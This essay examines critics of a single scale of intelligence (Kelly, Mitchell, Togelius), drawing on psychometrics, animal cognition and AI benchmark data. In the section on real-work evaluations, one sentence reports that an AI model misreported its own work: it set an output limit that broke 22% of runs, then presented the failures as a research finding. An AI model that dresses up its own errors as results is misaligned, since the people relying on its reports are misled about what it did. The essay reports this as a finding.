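# Critics who deny a single scale of intelligence: Kevin Kelly, Melanie Mitchell and Julian Togelius

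## What a single scale of intelligence would be, and who rejects it

A single scale of intelligence would rank every mind, whether animal, human or machine, by one number. People rely on something like it whenever they call a dog smarter than a goldfish or expect computers to become smarter than people. The idea matters more in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because some forecasts of very powerful machines treat intelligence as a quantity that a machine could keep gaining. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Julian Togelius have all objected to that view since 2017. Their objections differ considerably in strength and do not all have the same target.

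### Bostrom's line

The best-known version of the scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risks of machines far beyond human ability a mainstream topic. Bostrom places minds along a line, with animals low down, people higher up and future machines beyond them. In his 2015 TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he described AI starting at zero, reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work and that of a chimpanzee after many more. Later still it reaches the "village idiot", and moments after that it passes the physicist Edward Witten.

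The argument depends on the spacing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had drawn the same line earlier in *My Childhood Role Model*, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching and a long empty stretch to their right. He put them close together because they have the same brain parts and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. Bostrom's talk adds that only about 250,000 generations separate people from their last common ancestor with Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 word-symbols, and that complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve. Fairly small changes in the brain must therefore have taken people from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom infers that AI will probably pass the human level quickly, and that humanity's fate could then depend on machines as the fate of chimpanzees now depends on people.

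Yudkowsky recalls that when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected to the spacing and said Einstein belonged far off to the right. The forecasting group AI Impacts largely agrees with Hofstadter in *The range of human intelligence*. It cites chess programs, which took roughly forty years to improve from a weak club player's rating of 1300 to a world champion's 2800, and Go programs, which took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. These are narrow skills, mostly board games, and AI Impacts allows that general intelligence may behave differently. Distance on the line can also mean two things, which may not match. Yudkowsky measures how much brain designs differ, while Hofstadter seems to have had achievement in mind.

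Some uses of the line also require much more than others. Putting a mouse below a chimpanzee takes only an order. Calling the step from the village idiot to Einstein short takes distances, as on a thermometer. Bostrom's model of how quickly a machine might improve itself goes further still, since it makes intelligence a variable in an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimization power", meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through the case that worries Bostrom, in which some of the effort comes from the system itself. Then *O* = α*I* + β, where β is the contribution of outside engineers, and if *R* stays at a constant *k*, intelligence grows exponentially at the rate α/*k*. Benthall points out that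 Bostrom gives no units for *I*, *O* or *R*. The omission matters because another measure, *J* = ln(*I* + β/α), ranks systems in the same order as *I* but grows linearly. Someone who knows only how minds rank therefore cannot tell whether intelligence is growing exponentially or linearly.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of people in practically every field that matters. One could check that field by field, without combining the results into a single score. So objections to a single scale weaken forecasts of how fast AI will improve more than they weaken the idea of a superintelligent machine.

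### Four questions that come apart

Arguments on this subject tend to run four questions together:

- Is intelligence one quantity?
- Can it grow without limit?
- Are human minds general, or are they specialised for the problems that human ancestors faced?
- Can anyone define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the disputed term for AI with broad abilities, well enough to tell whether a machine has it?

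A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next. Benthall accepts treating intelligence as one quantity but still expects no explosion. He argues that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, because a system uses up the easy improvements first, growth becomes steady. He adds that some improvements in prediction, which he considers central to intelligence, have limits, since no system can be more than perfectly accurate or calculate faster than its hardware allows. The first argument is for slow growth and the second for limited growth, which are separate claims because steady growth has no ceiling. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted at length in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), raised the similar possibility that problems may grow in complexity so fast that people and machines face the same limit.

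Intelligence could also have many dimensions and no limit. Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, compares intelligence to colour, which has several components, each with a maximum, and then to volume, where several unlimited lengths multiply into one number. The comparisons show that having many dimensions is compatible with having no limit, but they aren't evidence about minds.

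In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale but keep the concept of general intelligence. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they hold that minds have it to different degrees in different directions. They would, however, drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. A list of tasks and pass marks might give AGI a workable definition without any scale, and even with a perfect scale, people would still argue about where AGI begins.

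The questions are related. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also cites, regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules. On that view there is "no one place to improve it", and a single project would struggle to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which makes an explosion less likely. But this conclusion depends on a further claim about where improvements come from, which does not follow from denying a single scale.

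### The general factor

Psychologists have come closest to putting a usable number on intelligence. If a large group of people takes a vocabulary test, a memory test and a set of visual puzzles, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such a pattern with a small number of variables that nobody observes directly. In its simplest form, with scores on every test rescaled to an average of zero and a variance of one, the model for person *p* on test *i* is

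$$x_{ip} = \lambda_i g_p + e_{ip}$$

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, λ is the test's "loading", meaning how strongly its scores depend on *g*, and *e* covers everything else. If the *e* terms are uncorrelated with one another and with *g*, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. The analyst starts with the table of correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce it.

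Similar tests correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict, so a single number does not fully describe a person's abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which Togelius calls arguably the dominant theory of human intelligence, therefore adds about ten broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and processing speed, that correlate with *g* but are distinct from it. Togelius also notes that IQ tests have an upper limit, so nobody can score 500, however many questions they get right.

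*g* cannot by itself rank species or machines, because it describes how members of a group differ from one another, not how able the group is as a whole. If everyone in the group gained fifty points on every test, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. Extending *g* from people to crows or language models would take tests that measure the same thing in both groups, and evidence that abilities go together in the new group as they do in people. Applying this to AI, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that solving IQ-style puzzles may go with some wider capacity "in one species", so a language model that beats the human average on an IQ test has not thereby shown that capacity.

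Researchers might still find a general factor among animals or among AI systems, but it would be a new discovery about that group and would not place its members on the human scale.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from the other end, with a definition meant to cover any agent whatever. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they take intelligence to be a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

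$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, which might be a person, a rat or a program. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a board game, that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays finite. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards over all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

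Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure. Finding *K*(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will stop (the halting problem). The sum also runs over infinitely many environments. Researchers have built computable approximations, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

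The weights cause a different problem. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs twenty more bits than another gets about a millionth of the weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) includes the objection that the simplest problems then get a very high weight. Program length also depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the program, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of that machine "highly nontrivial".

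An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a board game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the maze takes 3 bits to write and the game takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A's weighted total is 0.119 to B's 0.063. In a language that swaps the two lengths, B leads by 0.109 to 0.053. A change of language is certain to preserve the order only when one agent dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

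Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence in nearly the same words as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion, and the disagreement is entirely about how to weight different tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that reduces performance to one score, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity. Occam's razor is a respectable principle for choosing between hypotheses, but it is much less clear why it should also decide how much a maze counts relative to a board game.

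### Where the three critics stand

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum with intelligence realism at one end and pluralism at the other. A realist holds that one universal process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist denies all three claims and holds that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure, that each makes sense only within its own environment, and that comparisons across systems are impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues count universal intelligence as realist. They also count *g* as realist when people take it for a real capacity, but not when they treat it as a convenient statistical summary. They acknowledge a problem with full pluralism.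 If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Kelly makes the boldest claim of the three. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he says that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Elsewhere in the essay he makes the milder claim that animals might share a general intelligence but that nobody has a measurement of it. He also says that squirrels are better than people at remembering where they put their acorns. A strict pluralist could not make that comparison, so Kelly's position is somewhat less extreme than strict pluralism. He rejects an overall measure of intelligence but accepts comparisons of specific abilities.

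Mitchell wrote in 2024 that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is not something that can be measured on a single scale and increased at will, but a complex mix of general and specialised abilities, mostly suited to a particular evolutionary niche. Those scientists could be mistaken even if she reports their view accurately. Oldenburg and colleagues use her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* as their example of a pluralist reading of AI progress. The label fits loosely, since her description includes general abilities, and she grants that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence.

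Togelius's position is the hardest to place. He accepts that factor analysis measures something real and useful in people, but he doubts that the concept of intelligence applies beyond humans. In April 2023 he called intelligence "largely meaningless" outside that narrow context. By August he was more careful, writing that it is "very questionable" to see intelligence as an unbounded scalar value that does not depend on the kind of machine or organism. The view he questions has three parts, and someone could agree with him by rejecting any one of them, for instance by keeping a single number but giving it an upper limit. He does not say which part he would reject, and he admits in the same post that he is confused.

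## Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in April 2017 against the belief that AI will soon become far smarter than people and take over. The central idea was two years old by then. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) he had described human thinking as one species of thinking among many, and AI as a way to create others. The later essay, on his blog The Technium, turns this into an argument with roughly these steps:

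1. Evolution is not a ladder. Every species alive today has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans.
2. Intelligence is not a ladder either. It combines many types of cognition, and no evidence puts animals as different as parrots, dolphins, octopuses and gorillas in order.
3. Each mind has its own mix of strengths and weaknesses. The squirrel that out-remembers people on acorns is dim in other ways.
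4. Therefore "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly's premise that all species are equally evolved adds little, because cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved and cheetahs are still faster. He removes one bad reason for believing in a scale of intelligence, the idea that evolution climbs towards humans, but someone could still establish a scale by measurement. His list of animals matters more, though there he argues from an absence of evidence. He had also made a broad comparison himself in 2015, when he wrote that people call human intelligence "general purpose" because it can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds they have met.

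Kelly also argues that engineers can never optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones, and that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, which might be close to the human level. Both claims would matter even if a single scale existed. He argues that only something like brain tissue could produce very human-like thought, and that building it would cost too much. He adds that progress needs experiments as well as intelligence, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

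Kelly ends less firmly than he begins. He concedes that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that intelligence might turn out to have no limit. This fits badly with his calling the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. If a future measurement could show that machines are smarter than humans, the phrase already means something, even though nobody can yet apply it.

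### From "many dimensions" to "meaningless"

Suppose three minds take tests of two abilities, say spatial memory and verbal reasoning:

| Mind | Spatial memory | Verbal reasoning | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

A and B fit Kelly's argument. A is ahead if spatial memory gets more than 0.4 of the weight, B is ahead if it gets less, and we can't choose between weightings from the scores alone. But C scores higher than A and B on both abilities, so it comes first whatever the weights, and we can say that C is smarter than A without assuming a single scale.

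Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to this argument in 2017 in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He points out that playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because they are all far better at each skill. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, and thinks the period when each is ahead in some dimensions could last quite a while.

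Kelly has an answer to this. People know what playing centre field involves, as a reader pointed out under Felten's post, but there is no agreed list of the parts of intelligence. The longer the list, the harder it is for one mind to dominate another. Add a third ability on which C scores 10 and A scores 20, and C no longer dominates A. If two minds were compared on ten unrelated abilities and each comparison were a coin toss, one or the other would win all ten about once in 500 times. Kelly talks of hundreds of dimensions and predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people.

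That standard is so strict that humans fail it too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide. A machine could likewise be dangerous without surpassing humans on every dimension, provided it was far enough ahead on the ones that confer control.

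Kelly could reply that Russell has changed the subject from intelligence to power, and that human power over chimpanzees comes from language, tools and shared knowledge rather than from one quantity. I think he would be right, but it would not help him much, because Russell's worry, like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, can be stated one ability at a time, for instance planning, persuasion or hacking. Kelly's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that anyone who says "smarter than humans" needs to say at what, unless one side is ahead on everything that matters.

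How often one mind dominates another depends on how strongly abilities go together, and researchers have measured that in animals and in AI models.

### Ranking animals

Before Kelly wrote, there was some evidence that primates could be ranked by intelligence. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson pooled published experiments that gave nonhuman primates nine kinds of test in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006). No genus did especially well on one particular kind of test, but some genera did better overall than others, and great apes outperformed the other lineages.

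The experiments came from many laboratories with different procedures. When later researchers gave several species the same tests, the order became less clear. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) reports that a general ability could not explain the differences between long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. In *The lemur baseline* (2020), three lemur species took tests that four species of apes and monkeys had already taken. Apes and baboons did better than lemurs on spatial tasks, but the lemurs matched apes and monkeys on social ones, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. On the theory-of-mind tasks, which concern what others see and intend, every other species except mouse lemurs outscored the great apes.

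Other researchers look for a general factor within a species. Like *g* in people, such a factor cannot rank one species against another. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of one in mice, dogs, nonhuman primates and some birds, and says that it typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) also report evidence of one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

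The evidence from animals is thinner than the evidence from people. According to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, three earlier studies each reported 15 correlations between tasks, of which 8, 6 and 12 respectively were below 0.25. Such studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. *A Modular Mind?* also cites work in which one factor was not enough to explain chimpanzees' scores.

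Kelly's second premise is therefore too strong for primates, which researchers can rank roughly, with exceptions. None of this work compares a parrot with a dolphin or an octopus, and it would be hard to design a fair test for animals with such different bodies and senses.

### A general factor among AI models

AI models are easier to test, and their abilities are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). If ten normally distributed abilities all had correlations of 0.73 with one another, one model would dominate the other, beating it on all ten, in nearly 40% of random pairs, compared with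 one in 500 if the abilities were unrelated.

Estimates of how much of the variance a single factor explains range from about half to 90%, depending on the models and tests. Some of these studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) puts the share at about half, using a broad collection of benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found 66% across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports 79% for 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.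 For human test batteries, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60%.

Part of the factor reflects progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models would show strong correlations even if the abilities were unrelated. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. A large general factor remains in both studies.

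The correlation between models' benchmark scores could come from the way companies build them. Krakauer notes that developers train on overlapping text from the internet and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

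Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude (hence the name "Claudiness"). Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at maths. But the component is only borderline significant, and the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence. Kelly could accept the contingent world, since models would then line up because of how companies spend their money, and a company that spent it differently could build a model that didn't fit the line.

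Krakauer claims that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. Once he subtracts it, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turn negative, and the average is −0.24. This supports Kelly less than it seems to, because the subtraction would produce an average of about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation below zero. The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positive. Competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, but 19 models is a small sample.

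Zhu ran a more informative test. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. Three factors predicted slightly better with the most accurate methods, which were linear, although one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The scores therefore seem to contain some information that is lost in a single number.

### Equal scores, unequal work

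Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale based on the general factor. It combines 41 benchmarks, estimates how hard each one is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for doing well on hard ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra scores 164.

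The differences can be larger outside benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but still failed tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test.

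A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Such a gap is compatible with a strong general factor. If one component explains 79% of the variance, as in Zhu's data, two models with the same general score will typically differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on any one benchmark. The best models also have very similar general scores, so the remaining 21% matters a lot in determining which is better for a particular job. The index is good for telling an old model from a new one but much less useful for choosing between two of the best. However, Hong's tasks come from a single organisation, and other work might produce a smaller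 gap or favour the other model.

### Do specialists beat generalists?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supported Kelly's claim about trade-offs in a 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel compares a superintelligence to an organism that would outdo every other species in that species' own environment, tolerating more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunting better than orcas. He says such a creature can be defined but could not exist. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm with an advantage on one class of problems must have a disadvantage on another.

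The theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely anyone is to meet them. Hoel acknowledges this and relies on a looser principle that adapting a mind to one task handicaps it at others. A reader replied in a comment on the essay that none of this stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, which seems to me decisive. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a mind is as good as its resources allow. In the table above, moving from A to B sacrifices one ability for another, while moving from A to C improves both. Nobody has shown that humans are close to running out of improvements like the move from A to C.

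Developments since 2017 mostly count against Kelly's view here. Large language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks, and Epoch AI describes a field dominated by models that at least try to do everything, with a few specialised coding models remaining. OpenAI says a single model, GPT-6 Astra, can fill in forms, analyse scientific data, build websites and troubleshoot software. Hoel has since added a note conceding that single agents now do very well across many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

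Generalist models remain uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. However, Fable 5.1, which beat the earlier Astra on software, is also a generalist. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but well behind in some important areas. So Kelly was wrong that general-purpose machines would lose out to specialised ones, but his prediction that no single machine would beat people at everything has held so far.

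### Growth and limits

Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence by any measure. Only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, he said, and AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. When Kelly asked about this, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a prominent believer in exponential progress, told him that capability rises one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity.

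At least one measure of output has since grown much faster than that. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by human evaluators. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is about four doublings in 13 months, though a percentage cannot keep doubling for long. Kelly allowed that things might change after 2017.

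Whether intelligence is growing exponentially also depends on how it is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural zero, so a model with twice another's score can't meaningfully be called twice as capable. If Kelly is right that intelligence has no single metric, the question has no single answer, and his own denial of exponential growth has to be about particular measures.

Kelly argues that intelligence has limits mainly by analogy with physics. He says temperature, speed, space and time are all finite, so reason probably is too, and humans might already be at the maximum. However, physicists do not know whether space is finite. Even where a limit exists, it may be far away. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but aircraft are still much faster than people. Kelly also describes calculators and search engines as already far beyond people at arithmetic and memory,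 which counts against a human maximum. Other abilities may have limits nearer to the human level, but he offers no way to tell which ones.

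## Mitchell's argument that narrow success does not add up to general intelligence

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, starts from failed predictions about AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) traces such mistakes to four fallacies about intelligence that experts share with the public. Her argument is mostly about what people can conclude from a machine's success at one thing, whereas Kelly's is about what minds are like. She does not claim that human-level machines are impossible.

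### The monkey and the moon

The first fallacy is to put narrow AI, which does one task or a few related ones, on a continuum with general intelligence. People see a machine do something amazing in one area and assume that the whole field has moved closer to general AI. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People hailed each as a step towards something much bigger. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell writes that the unexpected obstacle to progress in AI has always been common sense.

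The argument combines a claim about evidence with a forecast. The claim is that winning at chess does not show that general AI is close, and Deep Blue supports it. The forecast is that the methods of the day would stop making progress, as a climber does at the top of a tree. GPT-3 has turned out to be a poor example of this. Its successors still learn by predicting the next word, with a great deal of further training on top, and they now do many kinds of work. Models of this kind produced the rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%.

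*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, objects that GPT-3 was already far more general than a chess program. The reviewer puts chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, which makes GPT-3 1,000 times as general as the chess program and leaves it a factor of 100 short of the goal. The reviewer admits that the percentages are based on a crude guess about how many tasks each covers, but also assumes what Mitchell disputes, that chess programs, GPT-3 and people can be placed on a single scale. The reviewer's better argument is that DeepMind moved rapidly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which used related methods to learn several games.

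Mitchell has since had to reconsider. In 2021 she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines could not transfer their skill to any domain they had not trained on. Her example was a program that played an Atari game very well but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle up a few pixels. Strogatz put the remark to her in July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* She replied that the Atari program was a different kind of system, and that language models have trained on so much that in some sense they don't need to transfer anything. She also said she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could get AI this far.

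Her distinction is fair, but it makes the original claim very hard to test. If every success is attributed to something more or less like it in the training data, no success could ever show transfer. Strogatz had raised a difficult case, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which an AI model had solved by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. Mitchell agreed that this was creative. But it reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, mostly junk, and needed a person to pick out the good ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had gone down. That number would show how efficient the search was, but the solution would still have been missing from the training data, because nobody had found it yet.

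### Easy for whom?

The second fallacy is to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how much effort it takes a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. The senses and movement developed over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, so they underrate how hard it is. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, Mitchell asked who it was challenging for. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, and which was far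 beyond any machine in 2021.

The paradox is a problem for Bostrom's scale, on which a machine that reaches the physicist has already passed the village idiot. If tasks rank differently in difficulty for people and machines, a machine can do the physicist's mathematics and still fail at things the village idiot does easily. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities "strange intelligence".

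Some of the tasks on Mitchell's list have since become easy for machines. She included conversation among the things that people do without thought but that are hardest for machines, and ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after her paper. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, though years later than carmakers had promised. Housework has not become easy for machines. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver through a computer, so its rise is not evidence of progress at housework.

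Moravec's explanation may need amending even where his observation holds. Vision evolved long ago, yet recognising images was one of deep learning's early successes, once researchers had huge collections of photographs to train on. The supply of data may matter more than the age of the skill. People have written down a great deal of conversation and mathematics but recorded very little about how a broom feels in the hand. If data is the main obstacle, physical skills could become easier for machines once someone collects it.

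The LessWrong reviewer accepts the paradox but thinks researchers understood it long ago. Perhaps they did, but many people outside the field still think that if an AI can win a gold medal in mathematics, it must be able to do everything simpler.

### What the name of a test promises

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the code did what its name described. He suggested renaming the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and being misled by them is Mitchell's third fallacy. She quotes a DeepMind researcher saying that AlphaGo "thought it would win". She criticizes the names of benchmarks more strongly. When a model beats people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, headlines say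 that computers now answer questions better than people, although the test covers only a limited version of that skill. The model may not have beaten people even at the limited version, because many benchmarks contain statistical shortcuts to the right answers.

Mitchell made this the centre of her work in the following years. In December 2025 she gave a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and argued that researchers should study AI models as psychologists study babies and animals. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her talk, describes Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading questioners' faces, because he failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Mitchell wants AI researchers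 to run the same kind of control experiment, vary the questions, and study errors as closely as successes.

Her own group tried this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as give the answer. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the models' other correct answers, which a simple accuracy score would still count as successes, the rule they gave was wrong or was not the intended one, sometimes because it used the code numbers that stood for the colours.

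Most of the models' correct answers still came with the intended rule, and newer models have replaced the three Mitchell tested. When the models saw the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its size. A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, and Mitchell includes this among her principles.

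Mitchell's criticism of this fallacy has held up best of the four. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, describes a test in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Better models may not make these particular mistakes, but the results show that the tested models were less capable than their original scores suggested.

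### Thinking without a body

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell disputes the assumption that a computer with the brain's processing power and the right software would think as people do. She quotes one estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would probably be enough, and adds, "No body needed!" She contrasts this with embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that perceives, acts and feels. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures behind thought have rich links to those behind sensing and moving. Linguists point to the physical metaphors people use for abstract ideas, such as grasping a point or feeling down.

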